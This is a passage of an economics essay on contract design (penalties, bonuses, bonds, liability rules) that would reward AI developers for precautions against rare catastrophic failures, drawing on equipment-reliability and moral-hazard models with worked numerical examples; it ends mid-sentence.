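# Designing contracts that reward AI developers for avoiding rare catastrophic failures

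## Why rare failures are hard to write into a contract

When a public agency buys access to a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems on the market) from a private company, the model's worst failure could injure people who are not party to the contract. The agency wants the company to spend money on preventing that failure, but it cannot observe most of the spending. The failure is also so unlikely that it will probably not happen during the contract, whether or not the company is careful. Economists have long studied versions of this problem in industrial plants and banks, but its application to AI is recent.

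In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for government agencies, announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI. GSA obtained a 50% discount on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with no platform fee or minimum order. A month later it secured a 40% discount on Anthropic's Claude models, also priced by use, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Agencies use these models for routine work. The federal health department gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, and it listed its needs as chat, drafting, summarization and data analysis in a notice covered by FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). A price per token gives the developer a reason to make a model that people want to use, but no additional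 reason to prevent a disaster that would harm third parties.

Here, the buyer is whoever sets the contract's terms, which may be a purchasing firm, a public agency or, in some cases, a regulator acting for the public. The developer is the firm that builds the AI system and decides how much to spend on precautions. Precautions are costly steps, such as testing, security, monitoring or delaying a release, that lower the chance of a catastrophe. Economists call the buyer the principal and the developer the agent.

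This problem is called moral hazard, in which a party takes too little care because others cannot see its effort and bear much of the harm. If outsiders could observe a developer's precautions, it would be straightforward to pay for the right amount of them, as Biais, Mariotti and colleagues point out in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*. And if the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, nobody would need to watch, because it would take that harm into account itself. But under limited liability a company cannot lose more than it owns, and bankruptcy law protects it from the rest of the bill. Biais and colleagues cite Ohio v. Kovacs, a US Supreme Court case in which an industrial polluter used federal bankruptcy law to escape an order to clean up a toxic waste site. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for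 the harm it may do. Even a developer with 20 billion dollars of assets is judgment-proof against a 200-billion-dollar catastrophe.

Most AI model failures, such as wrong answers and service outages, happen often enough for buyers to count, and buyers know how to price failures they can count. *Contracting for Infrequent Restoration and Recovery of Mission-Critical Systems* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2010) quotes a US Army equipment contract that does this. Once a critical system has been down for 24 consecutive hours through no fault of the government, the contractor owes a credit for each half-hour of downtime. This is a performance-based contract, which pays for measured results (here, working equipment) rather than for labour and parts.

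*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A week-long outage at a benefits office would not meet this definition, however many people it hurt.

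### A worked example

Suppose that precautions cost a developer 100 million dollars a year and lower the chance of a catastrophe in any one year from 0.3% to 0.1%. The catastrophe would do 200 billion dollars of harm. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured such rates for AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved even the earlier task of systematically identifying risk events that have no historical precedent.

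The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of catastrophic failures per year. Precautions lower it from 0.003 to 0.001, a difference (Δλ) of 0.002. At 200 billion dollars of harm per failure, the precautions avoid 400 million dollars of expected harm each year, four times what they cost, so society should want them.

Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008), in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, start from the same comparison. In their model, accidents arrive at rate λ if the agent takes care and at λ + Δλ if the agent shirks. Care is worth having when the harm multiplied by Δλ exceeds what the agent gains by shirking. Here those amounts are 400 million and 100 million dollars. They also require the activity to earn more than the expected harm that remains even with care. In the example, this remaining harm is 200 million dollars a year, because precautions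 remove only two-thirds of the risk and a careful developer can still have a catastrophe.

A developer that skips the precautions is certain to save 100 million dollars this year. Taking them would avoid 400 million dollars in harm, but almost all of that benefit would go to other people.

### What a clean record proves

A buyer who waits several years and rewards the developer if no catastrophe occurs will learn little about whether the developer was careful. If the annual probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% with precautions and 0.3% without them, a developer that takes precautions has a probability of about 0.990 (0.999^10) of getting through ten years without one. For a developer that skips them, the probability is about 0.970 (0.997^10). The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far the clean record should move the buyer's opinion. Here it is about 1.02,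 so a buyer who began with even odds that the developer was careful would finish the decade at 50.5%.

| Length of clean record | Probability with precautions | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the developer was careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 0.998 | 0.993 | 1.005 | 50.1% |
| 10 years | 0.990 | 0.970 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 100 years | 0.905 | 0.740 | 1.22 | 55% |
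| 1,000 years | 0.368 | 0.050 | 7.4 | 88% |

The top row uses the length of GSA's agreement with OpenAI. An undecided agency would need to see about 1,470 years without a failure to become 95% confident.

The buyer would learn more from a catastrophe, but still could not be sure that the developer was careless. A catastrophe is three times as likely in a given year without precautions as with them, so the same undecided agency should move to 75% confidence that the developer was careless, leaving a one in four chance that it is blaming a careful firm. The agency will very probably never see a catastrophe, since the chance of at least one over ten years is about 1% with precautions and 3% without.

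A buyer could ask something else, namely whether the failure rate is low enough, whatever the developer did to get it there. Carmakers face this question with self-driving vehicles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give the standard formula for the number of failure-free trials that a claim requires:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − λ)

They found that fully autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same formula, showing that an AI system's failure rate is no higher than the example's 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 system-years without a failure, where a system-year is one AI system in use for one year.

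Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. An honest developer whose precautions had brought its rate to exactly 0.1% would therefore have only a 5% chance of passing the test, because it would have to go 3,000 years without a failure. A weaker test, which rules out only the careless rate of 0.3%, requires about 1,000 years without a failure, and the same developer would have a 37% chance of passing it.

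Some engineers prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the record with a starting assumption, but this does not help much when the record is short. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a version that initially treats every failure probability between zero and one as equally likely. After n clean trials, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). Ten clean years therefore give an estimate of one in twelve, or about 8% a year. That is far above either rate in the example, and nearly all of it comes from the starting assumption.

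A developer can collect far more trials by testing a model before release than by waiting for years to pass. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that an evaluation may cover thousands or even millions of inputs, while a deployed system may process billions. By the same formula, a million test inputs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow some 3,000 failures in a billion uses. This also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. If a rare kind of input appears only in deployment, a forecast based on the tests will tend to be too low.

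These calculations assume that the chance of failure is constant and that trials are independent. AI purchases can violate both assumptions. GSA's discount applies across OpenAI's ChatGPT models, so the model in use can change during the contract, and a clean year with one model is weak evidence about its replacement. A buyer also can't reach 3,000 system-years by counting 300 agencies over ten years if they all run the same model, because one flaw could make them all fail at once. Some failures, such as the theft of a model's internal parameters, can also go unnoticed and so be missing from the record. These problems mostly make a clean record weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

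Incentives can still work even if the contract doesn't reveal whether the developer was careful, as long as the developer expects to lose more by being careless than by taking precautions. In the example, precautions reduce the developer's expected annual loss by 0.2% of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Because that percentage is so small, the potential loss must be very large to justify the precautions, but limited liability again restricts how much the developer can lose.

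Buyers can give a developer something to lose in several ways. They can defer part of the developer's payment and release it only if no specified failure has come to light. They can include a clawback, which makes the developer return money already paid, or require a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the developer provides in advance and forfeits if a specified event occurs. The developer also has future business to lose if the buyer can credibly leave. The health department planned to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition because, it said, only Claude could meet its needs. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice of this plan looked like an admission of dependence. Insurance moves the loss to an insurer, who then has the same difficulty as the buyer in seeing how careful the developer is.

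Other contract terms do not depend on a catastrophe occurring. A buyer can inspect the developer's precautions, or tie payment to warning signs, meaning observable events (such as near misses) or test results that are more common when a catastrophe is more likely.

### Whose losses count

In the equipment contracts that Kim and colleagues studied, the buyer is also the party harmed by a failure. Intel requires suppliers to respond within 15 minutes when its chip-making machines fail, and Intel bears the direct consequences if they do not. This gives the buyer strong reason to bargain hard over reliability.

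Suppose a private buyer of the AI system in the example would bear 2 billion of the 200 billion dollars of harm. Precautions are worth 0.002 times 2 billion dollars to this buyer, or 4 million dollars a year, so paying 100 million for them would be against its own interest. It might not even pay the 4 million, since precautions protect all of the developer's customers and each can hope that another will pay. The precautions can go unfunded even when the two firms bargain well, because the people who would gain most from them are not part of the negotiation.

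A regulator counts the full 200 billion in harm, so for a regulator the precautions are clearly worth buying. Its rules also reach further than any one customer's contract. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Defense Department had awarded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each. The full value of one contract would pay for two years of the example's precautions, with nothing left for other work, and it is a thousandth of the harm. A legislature can bind a developer whoever its customers are. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

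Public agencies serve the public, but when they buy AI they tend to act like other buyers. When GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, it put the savings from its purchasing programme at about 1.68 billion dollars, some 1.4 billion of it from AI deals, and the protection it mentioned was for government data. It is reasonable for an agency to look after its budget and its own secrets, but protecting bystanders is a wider aim, and an agency will pursue it only if someone instructs it to and gives it the money. State law may not fill the gap, because California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

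Little of the evidence on what contract terms can do is about AI. Operations researchers and economists have built formal models of hidden effort and rare failure, some of which show how large a stake must be and when inspection works better than waiting. Laboratory experiments compare bonuses with penalties. Statistical studies track contracts, bonds and insurance in actual use, and case histories describe what happened where a contract put a price on catastrophe. For AI, there are purchase contracts, new laws, and tests and incident reports that bear on how careful developers have been. There are also proposals, largely untried, to charge or reward developers before any harm occurs or to have insurers monitor them.

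## Models of reliability contracts for equipment that seldom fails

Airlines, armed forces and data centres often hire the maker of a machine to maintain it. The older kind of contract paid for the spare parts and labour used in repairs, which gave the supplier little reason to prevent breakdowns. In 2003 the US Defense Department told its programme managers to pay instead for availability, the share of time equipment is fit to use. Commercial airlines call this arrangement "power by the hour".

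*Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) models these contracts as a problem of hidden effort. A buyer needs its fleet of aircraft to be available for a minimum share of the time. Parts fail at random, and if the supplier has no spare, the aircraft waits for the repair. The supplier decides how many spares to hold and how much effort to put into cutting costs, and the buyer sees neither decision. If neither side minds risk, a fixed fee plus a payment for availability leads the supplier to make the same choices as a single firm running the whole operation. If either side dislikes risk, no contract achieves this. The best contract then combines a fixed fee, a payment for availability and a share of the supplier's costs, which shifts some of the risk to the buyer.

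*Reliability or Inventory?* (2007), a companion paper by the same three authors, lets the supplier redesign the product so that it fails less often. It finds that a supplier usually spends too little on reliability and holds too many spares, because spares are another way to keep aircraft flying. Paying for availability reduces both errors compared with paying for spares, and removes them if the supplier also owns the spares, since the supplier then bears the full cost of relying on them. The paper cites early reports from the US Navy that availability rose from 67% to 85% for F/A-18 fighters and from 62% to 94% for Aegis cruisers after the switch to paying for availability. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group. They also concern equipment that had been out of action about a third of the time, so the Navy did not have to wait long to see whether its suppliers were doing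 better.

### A penalty for downtime when failures are rare

In 2010 Kim and colleagues turned to equipment that may not fail at all during a contract. Failures arrive at random at an average rate λ, which both sides know. Before the contract period starts, the supplier chooses its repair capacity μ, meaning the staff, parts and tools it keeps ready. An average repair then takes a time of 1/μ. The supplier already has some capacity, μ₀, and each further unit costs it c. The buyer cannot observe this choice, so it bases the payment T on downtime:

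T = w − pX

Here w is a fixed fee, X is a measure of downtime and p is the penalty for each unit of it. The supplier judges the contract by

expected payment − η × (variance of payment) − c(μ − μ₀)

where η measures how much it dislikes uncertain income. The middle term is the risk premium, the extra money that a supplier needs before it will accept a payment that depends partly on luck.

A buyer that cared only about total uptime would stop paying for repair capacity as failures became rarer, because the machine would almost always be working. But when it did fail, it might stay broken for an intolerably long time. Kim and colleagues therefore add a limit on the average repair time, as many real service contracts do. In their example, the contract lasts 100 days, the supplier's existing capacity gives an average repair time of 20 hours, and the buyer wants 12. They assume that a day's revenue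 is worth as much as the whole upgrade. Even so, if the buyer expects five or fewer failures during the contract, the 12-hour target determines how much capacity to buy, not lost revenue.

Hypothetical dollar figures show how the rarity of failures affects the contract terms. Suppose the upgrade from 20 hours to 12 costs the supplier $1 million, and the supplier would pay $40,000 to avoid a standard deviation of $1 million in its income. Suppose also that repair times have a standard deviation equal to their mean. Kim and colleagues' formulas for a penalty on total downtime then give the following results.

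| Expected failures in 100 days | Average time between failures | Penalty per day of downtime | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 days | $0.93 million | $0.09 million |
| 0.5 | 200 days | $6.6 million | $0.43 million |
| 0.05 | 5.5 years | $30 million | $0.88 million |
| 0.005 | 55 years | $106 million | $1.12 million |

The upgrade is the same in every row. The penalty has to rise because the supplier becomes less likely to pay it, and it goes to infinity as λ approaches zero. The risk premium rises too, because good and bad luck can be expected to even out over many repairs but not over one or none. This is why Kim and colleagues conclude that performance contracts are least efficient when the equipment almost never fails. They found the same pattern when the buyer, rather than the supplier, was risk-averse.

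In this example the premium approaches a limit of 1.25 million dollars, a quarter more than the upgrade costs. It stays finite because the variance of downtime goes to zero as the penalty goes to infinity, and the two effects balance. Kim and colleagues consider it an advantage of performance contracts that their cost stays finite even in extreme cases.

That reassurance depends on the supplier being able to pay any penalty. In the bottom row, the supplier expects to receive about 2.1 million dollars after penalties, enough to cover the upgrade and the risk premium, but a single outage of average length would cost it 53 million. A small repair firm that signed such a contract would expect to go bankrupt if the machine broke, so the full penalty would not influence its decisions.

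### Total downtime or average downtime

The US Army clause quoted earlier penalizes total downtime, with a credit for every half-hour. Other contracts use the average. Kim and colleagues mention a voice and data provider that promised an average restoration time of 4.0 hours for each circuit. Although similar, the two measures give suppliers different reasons to invest.

With a penalty on total downtime, a supplier that expects more failures buys more repair capacity, because faster repairs reduce both the penalties it expects to pay and the uncertainty in its income. With a penalty on average downtime per outage, ten outages of 12 hours cost the supplier no more than one. A higher failure rate also makes the average more predictable, because it covers more outages. A supplier that invests partly to guard against bad luck then has less reason to do so, and beyond some point its capacity falls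 as the failure rate rises. When failures are very rare, the difference between the two penalties disappears, because there will probably be at most one outage, and the average of one outage is the same as the total.

If the supplier cannot affect the failure rate, as with earthquakes, the average is usually the better measure. It does not penalize the supplier for the number of disasters, which is pure luck, so the risk premium is lower. Kim and colleagues calculate that the average is better for every value of λ if the standard deviation of repair times is less than 1.4 times their mean, which is true of most common distributions.

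The answer often changes when the supplier can pay to make failures rarer. A penalty on total downtime rewards it for doing so if p is large enough to cover the cost. A penalty on average downtime can discourage it. When failures are fairly frequent, the supplier in the model always chooses the higher failure rate, because this saves the cost of the improvement and makes its average steadier. This seems decisive for an AI service, since developers control much of what causes their outages, including when they release updates and how much spare computing capacity they keep. If a buyer penalized only the average, the developer could have many short outages and still comply fully with the contract.

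### Contracts that respond to the record

The supplier in the 2010 model chooses its capacity only once. In *Optimal Contract for Machine Repair and Maintenance*, by Tian, Sun and Duenyas, the supplier decides at every moment whether to make an effort, and the buyer can adjust the terms as the record grows. Effort makes breakdowns rarer while the machine is working and speeds up repairs when it is broken. This supplier is indifferent to risk but has limited liability, so the buyer can never make it hand over money and can only reduce its future income.

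The buyer can run the contract with a meter that shows how much profit the supplier can still expect. In the simpler version, the meter climbs while the machine works, drops when it breaks, slides down during the repair and jumps when the repair is finished. The buyer reimburses the cost of effort throughout, but it pays a profit only once the meter reaches a cap. If the meter reaches zero, the contract ends. The drop at each breakdown must be at least

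cost of effort per unit of time ÷ reduction in the breakdown rate

In one of the paper's numerical examples, effort costs 0.8 and lowers the breakdown rate from 9 to 6, so each breakdown must reduce the supplier's pay by about 0.27 (0.8 divided by 3). If effort prevented only a tiny fraction of a breakdown each year, the same calculation would give a very large reduction in pay per breakdown.

When the meter is below the required drop, the supplier has too little to lose, so the optimal contract uses a lottery. If the meter stands at three-quarters of the required drop, for example, the buyer ends the contract with a probability of 25% and otherwise raises the meter to the full amount. The reasoning is sound, because the lottery leaves the supplier's expected profit unchanged and gives it a reason to be careful again if the contract continues. Still, it is hard to imagine a procurement office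 doing this.

In the same numerical example, a buyer with a working machine gains from hiring a supplier only if it can dismiss the supplier. It expects a profit of 2.03 if it hires nobody, 1.01 under the best contract that never ends and 2.39 under the optimal contract. Tian and colleagues also find that the buyer should not try to induce effort if the machine's revenue is below a minimum, which rises with the required drop.

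This result is discouraging for an agency that cannot easily change its AI supplier. The US health department could hardly threaten to leave after saying that only Claude would do. The meter also depends on breakdowns and repairs to move it. If a failure occurred only once in several centuries, the meter would rise to its cap and stay there whether or not the supplier made any effort.

### What a supplier reveals by accepting a penalty

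In the models so far, the buyer knows the failure rate, but with a new product, only the maker may know it. In *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts*, Bakshi, Kim and Savva (2015) ask whether the maker of a reliable product can prove its reliability through the contract terms it offers. Offering to pay a penalty for downtime can do this, because a firm whose product seldom fails expects to pay less.

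A reliable maker can prove its reliability at little cost if the buyer can check how many spares it holds. If the buyer cannot check, an unreliable maker can copy the offer and hold whatever stock suits it. To prevent this, the reliable maker has to offer a penalty larger than the buyer's actual loss from downtime. It then buys more spares than needed to reduce the risk of paying that penalty. Bakshi and colleagues apply the model to civil aviation, using estimates of 2 million dollars a month for the loss from a grounded aircraft and 70,000 dollars a month for the cost of a spare engine, and find that the waste can be substantial. Sharing one stock of spares among several customers saves money, but it can also make the penalty a weaker signal of reliability, because sharing lowers an unreliable maker's cost of matching it.

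This model offers an explanation for a pattern that the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004. Buyers were willing to pay for performance when a technology was mature, but preferred to pay for parts and labour when it was new because they had no baseline data on its reliability. AI systems may never leave that early stage, since developers replace their models so often.

An offer to pay for failures is a credible signal of quality in aviation because the maker of an unreliable engine expects to have to pay. Such an offer could also be credible for AI outages, since a developer knows more than its customers do about its servers and staffing and would lose money if it promised too much. An offer to pay for a catastrophe would be a much weaker signal. The developer may not know its own failure rate, in which case a generous offer shows only that it is optimistic. And if the penalty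 exceeds its assets, a careless developer can make the same offer as a careful one, knowing that it could never pay in full.

### Which AI clauses fit these models

After some months of use, an agency can estimate how often an AI service goes down, much as an airline can for its engines. There is no such record for catastrophes, and a guess is too inaccurate for setting a penalty. In the earlier 12-hour repair contract, suppose the supplier is indifferent to risk and the buyer believes failures are three times as common as they are. The buyer will set the penalty at a third of the necessary level, and the supplier's best response is to make no upgrade. An error of that size would not be unusual in any estimate of catastrophic AI risk.

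These models also assume that the failure ends. Repair capacity is valuable because it shortens the harm, and an hourly penalty makes sense because the harm lasts a limited time. This assumption holds for a chatbot that is offline for a morning, but not for a death or for the theft of a model's parameters, where nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Bakshi and colleagues note that even in aviation, contracts seldom charge suppliers according to the number of failures, because suppliers can argue that random failures are beyond their control. The usual clauses compensate the buyer after a failure but do little to prevent one.

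Developers can shorten some serious AI incidents. They can block an account being used for a cyberattack, withdraw a faulty update or cancel stolen passwords, and each hour saved may prevent harm. A clause on the speed of response suits such cases well. It resembles the 12-hour target, which matters because incidents are so rare that a slow response would hardly change total uptime. The buyer should measure response time from when the developer first has evidence of the problem and require logs to establish when that was, because otherwise a developer could improve its figures by being slow to notice.

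A downtime penalty could make a catastrophe more likely if it discourages a developer from shutting down a dangerous model. Suppose a developer discovers that its model is helping users to attack a power grid. The safest course may be to switch the model off, but a contract that penalizes every hour of downtime charges the developer for doing so. The companion paper on reliability quotes the economists Holmström and Milgrom on a general form of this problem, in which workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality because quantity is easier to measure. An AI contract should therefore exempt shutdowns made for safety. The developer should have to justify the exemption afterwards with evidence, since it might otherwise describe an ordinary outage as a safety measure.

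The penalty in these models reflects the buyer's own loss. That is roughly right for an outage, when the buyer's staff cannot work, but in the earlier catastrophe example, a penalty based on the private buyer's loss would cover only 1% of the harm. A developer can also deduct an outage credit from its next invoice, whereas the penalty for a very rare failure soon exceeds the value of the contract.

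An outage of a shared AI model, unlike an engine failure, can hit thousands of customers in the same minute. The contract models mostly leave this out. Kim and colleagues, for example, suggest that a supplier with many customers will worry less about risk, because their failures will not all come at once. When all of an AI developer's customers lose service together, it owes credits to everyone, and its engineers must decide whom to help first. Jansen (2016), in *Contract Design for Collaborative Response to Service Disruptions*, models a technology provider with several clients in trouble and too few staff to help them all at once. The provider can reward clients for investigating their faults and reporting them truthfully, but competition for help may still lead some of them to misreport.

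Jansen also studies computer failures that the client and the vendor must fix together. A client that prepares well makes the vendor's work more effective but also tempts the vendor to prepare less. An agency that keeps a second AI model ready for emergencies would face this trade-off, though the backup would probably still be worth having because it limits the damage from an outage and makes the agency's threat to leave the vendor more believable.

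For AI outages, then, a buyer has good reason to penalize total downtime, with an exemption for safety shutdowns and a separate limit on response time. It should not expect those clauses to reward the developer for testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting the model's parameters or delaying a release, because downtime does not measure these precautions. Kim and colleagues find a similar limit in contracts for ordinary machines. Where disruptions are very rare, they suggest the buyer consider doing the work itself or make a serious effort to monitor the supplier's investment continuously.

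## How large a penalty or bonus must be

A developer that skips precautions saves their cost, B, each year. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe by Δλ, which raises its own expected loss by its stake multiplied by Δλ. If the developer cares only about its average income, it will take the precautions when

stake × Δλ ≥ B

The smallest sufficient stake is therefore B/Δλ. In the running example, whose figures are illustrative, precautions cost 100 million dollars a year and lower the annual chance of a catastrophe by 0.002, so the developer must stand to lose at least 50 billion dollars.

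Biais and colleagues prove that the same condition is necessary and sufficient in a long-running contract, where the stake is the fall in the agent's total expected future earnings. Tian and colleagues require a drop in pay of the same form after a machine breaks down.

The harm does not appear in the formula because it determines only whether the precautions are worth taking. They are worth taking whenever the harm exceeds B/Δλ, so a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would take every worthwhile precaution. In the example, paying for a quarter of the harm would be enough.

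An ordinary contract falls far short of this. Suppose the Defense Department made the whole value of one of its $200 million AI contracts conditional on avoiding a catastrophe. The developer would spend at most $400,000 a year (0.002 × $200 million) to protect the contract. The example's precautions cost 250 times as much.

Delaying a release can cost much more than testing. Anthropic was making 47 billion dollars a year by May 2026, or about 0.9 billion a week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was nearing 70 billion by October (Dina, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, 2026). A developer can keep selling its old models while it holds back a new one, so a week's delay should cost less than a week's revenue, unless customers move to a rival and stay there. The table assumes that a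 delay costs 2 billion dollars in total.

| Precaution | Cost (B) | Cut in the year's chance of catastrophe (Δλ) | Smallest sufficient stake (B/Δλ) | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most that a $200 million contract supports | $0.4 million | 0.2 points | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Running example | $100 million | 0.2 points | $50 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Delay with the same effect | $2 billion | 0.2 points | $1,000 billion | $0.4 billion |
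| Delay to repair a serious flaw | $2 billion | 2 points | $100 billion | $4 billion |

Inducing the delay in the third row would take a trillion-dollar stake, but that delay is undesirable because it costs five times the harm it avoids. In the last row, testers have found a flaw that would raise the year's chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 2.1%. Waiting for the repair is worth twice its cost, and a stake of 100 billion dollars is enough to induce the developer to wait.

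The developer's incentive depends on its own estimate of Δλ. If its managers believe the precautions lower the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the true figure, they will not pay for them unless the stake is at least 500 billion dollars. A buyer may therefore do better by persuading the developer that the danger is real than by raising the penalty.

The buyer can also reduce B. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can reward the work using whatever poor measure exists, or it can weaken the rewards for other work that competes with it. Holmström suggests that BP's pressure on its exploration arm for measurable results may have contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A bonus for early delivery in an AI contract has a similar effect. If taking precautions means missing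 a deadline that carries a 10-million-dollar bonus, then B rises by 10 million and the necessary stake rises by 5 billion. Removing the bonus is much easier than raising the stake by that much.

### A penalty and a bonus of the same size

A buyer could create the 50-billion-dollar stake by charging the developer that amount after a catastrophe, or by paying it that amount for each year without one. The table shows how much the developer can expect to pay or receive in a year, before any other payment.

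| Contract | With precautions | Without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion penalty after a catastrophe | −$0.15 billion | −$0.15 billion |
| $50 billion bonus if there is no catastrophe | $49.85 billion | $49.85 billion |

Within each row the two amounts are equal, because 50 billion is exactly the point at which the developer is indifferent. A slightly larger stake would make it prefer to take precautions. (Whether people work harder to avoid a loss than to earn an equal gain is a question for experiments.)

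The penalty costs the buyer far less than the bonus. A careful developer has a 0.1% chance of paying the penalty, so it expects to pay 50 million dollars a year. It will not sign unless the fee covers this as well as the 100 million that the precautions cost. The buyer therefore pays a fee of 150 million and gets 50 million back on average, so its net payment equals the cost of the precautions. With the bonus, the buyer pays 50 billion dollars in 999 years out of 1,000, or 49.95 billion a year on average, to avoid 400 million dollars of expected harm.

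Penalty and bonus contracts become equivalent if the developer can pay in advance. Suppose it posts a bond of 50 billion dollars in January and gets it back in December if nothing has gone wrong. The December payment resembles a bonus, but it returns the developer's own money, so losing it is a penalty. A contract can turn any bonus into a penalty by charging the developer beforehand for the chance to earn it.

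Limited liability rules out a penalty larger than the developer's assets. A developer with 20 billion dollars can lose only that much, so the buyer must supply the other 30 billion of the 50 billion dollar stake as a bonus in every year without a catastrophe. Inducing precautions then costs the buyer 29.95 billion dollars a year on average. Each extra dollar that the developer can lose saves the buyer a dollar. But even a regulator that values the full 400 million dollars of avoided harm should refuse to pay unless the developer can put up at least 49.55 billion itself, because below that amount it is cheaper to accept carelessness.

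The bonus is partly a transfer to the developer, so society does not lose the full amount. But a government would have to raise the money through taxes, and voters would reasonably ask why an AI company should receive 30 billion dollars a year for avoiding a catastrophe that almost certainly would not have happened anyway.

A long relationship reduces what the buyer must pay each year, because the same money can be at stake year after year. Suppose the developer values money a year from now at about 5% less than money today. A profit of 2.55 billion dollars a year that would end permanently after a catastrophe is then worth 50 billion to it. This yearly profit is a twentieth of the annual bonus but still more than six times the harm avoided, so it makes little sense for a buyer to create it only to encourage care. If the developer already earns such a profit, a credible threat to end the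 business could put that money at stake for very little cost.

### Very large punishments that are rarely used

A $50 billion penalty with a 0.1% chance of being used resembles a well-known result in economics. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) showed that an employer who cannot see a worker's effort may be able to do almost as well as one who can.

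In the version Holmström explains, a risk-averse worker's output equals effort plus normally distributed luck. The employer pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low level, and punishes the worker severely if it does. The employer then repeatedly lowers that level and makes the punishment harsher, keeping the incentive to work hard the same. A hard-working employee becomes less and less likely to be punished, and needs almost no extra pay for bearing the risk.

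The scheme works because very low output is strong evidence of laziness. If hard work raises average output by one standard deviation, a lazy worker is about 33 times as likely as a hard-working one to produce output three standard deviations below the lazy worker's average. At five standard deviations below, the ratio is about 245, and it rises without limit as output falls.

In the AI example, a catastrophe is only three times as likely without precautions as with them. If L is this ratio, a careful developer facing the smallest sufficient penalty expects to pay

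B/(L − 1)

each year. With L equal to 3, this is 50 million dollars. If L were 245, it would be about 0.4 million. A careful developer in the example therefore runs a real risk of a ruinous penalty, and if its owners dislike risk, they will want extra pay for accepting it. Raising the penalty above 50 billion doesn't improve the evidence, so a buyer cannot repeat Mirrlees's trick by making the punishment more and more severe.

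Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It works only if the worker can be made to suffer without limit, whereas a company's owners can lose only what they have invested. He also notes that a scheme with a single cutoff works badly when the worker learns something about the likely result before choosing how hard to work. For example, a salesperson who is far from this month's target may save new orders for next month. Similarly, if a developer learns in June that its model may already have helped with an attack, a $50 billion penalty gives it a strong reason to keep quiet. A contract with large penalties for catastrophes therefore also needs separate penalties for hiding evidence of them.

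Holmström's lecture also helps answer whether the penalty should rise with the damage. He considers a householder who can make a burglary less likely but cannot affect how much the burglar takes. The best insurance policy makes the householder pay a fixed sum after any burglary, because the size of the loss provides no further information about the householder's care. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer's precautions affect only the chance of a catastrophe, the penalty should be 50 billion dollars whether the harm is 100 billion or 300 billion. If the developer can also limit the damage, for example by shutting the model down quickly, the penalty should depend on the amount of damage.

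### Developers that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a classic paper on the legal side of the problem, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. Because the utility can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on safety.

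The effect of an injurer's limited assets depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell shows that an injurer with very few assets then takes no care, and that above some level its care rises with its assets. In the example, a developer with $20 billion would spend up to $40 million a year on precautions with the same effect, but not $100 million.

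Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it was careless. This strengthens the incentive to take care, because a careful developer avoids liability altogether. In the example, a careless developer has a 0.3% chance each year of losing its assets. The rule therefore reduces the stake needed to make precautions worthwhile by a third, to $33 billion ($100 million divided by 0.003).

This saving depends on a court correctly judging, after the catastrophe, whether the developer took care. If the court wrongly blames 20% of careful developers and wrongly excuses 20% of careless ones, the necessary stake rises to about $45 billion, nearly the same as under strict liability. A buyer that prefers a negligence rule should therefore require records of tests and decisions that will survive a catastrophe.

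Another weakness of the negligence rule is that a careful developer would pay nothing for the harm that remains despite its precautions, which is an expected 200 million dollars a year. It could therefore profit from running a system even if the system's benefit were only 100 million dollars a year.

Shavell considers several remedies, none of which fully solves the problem:

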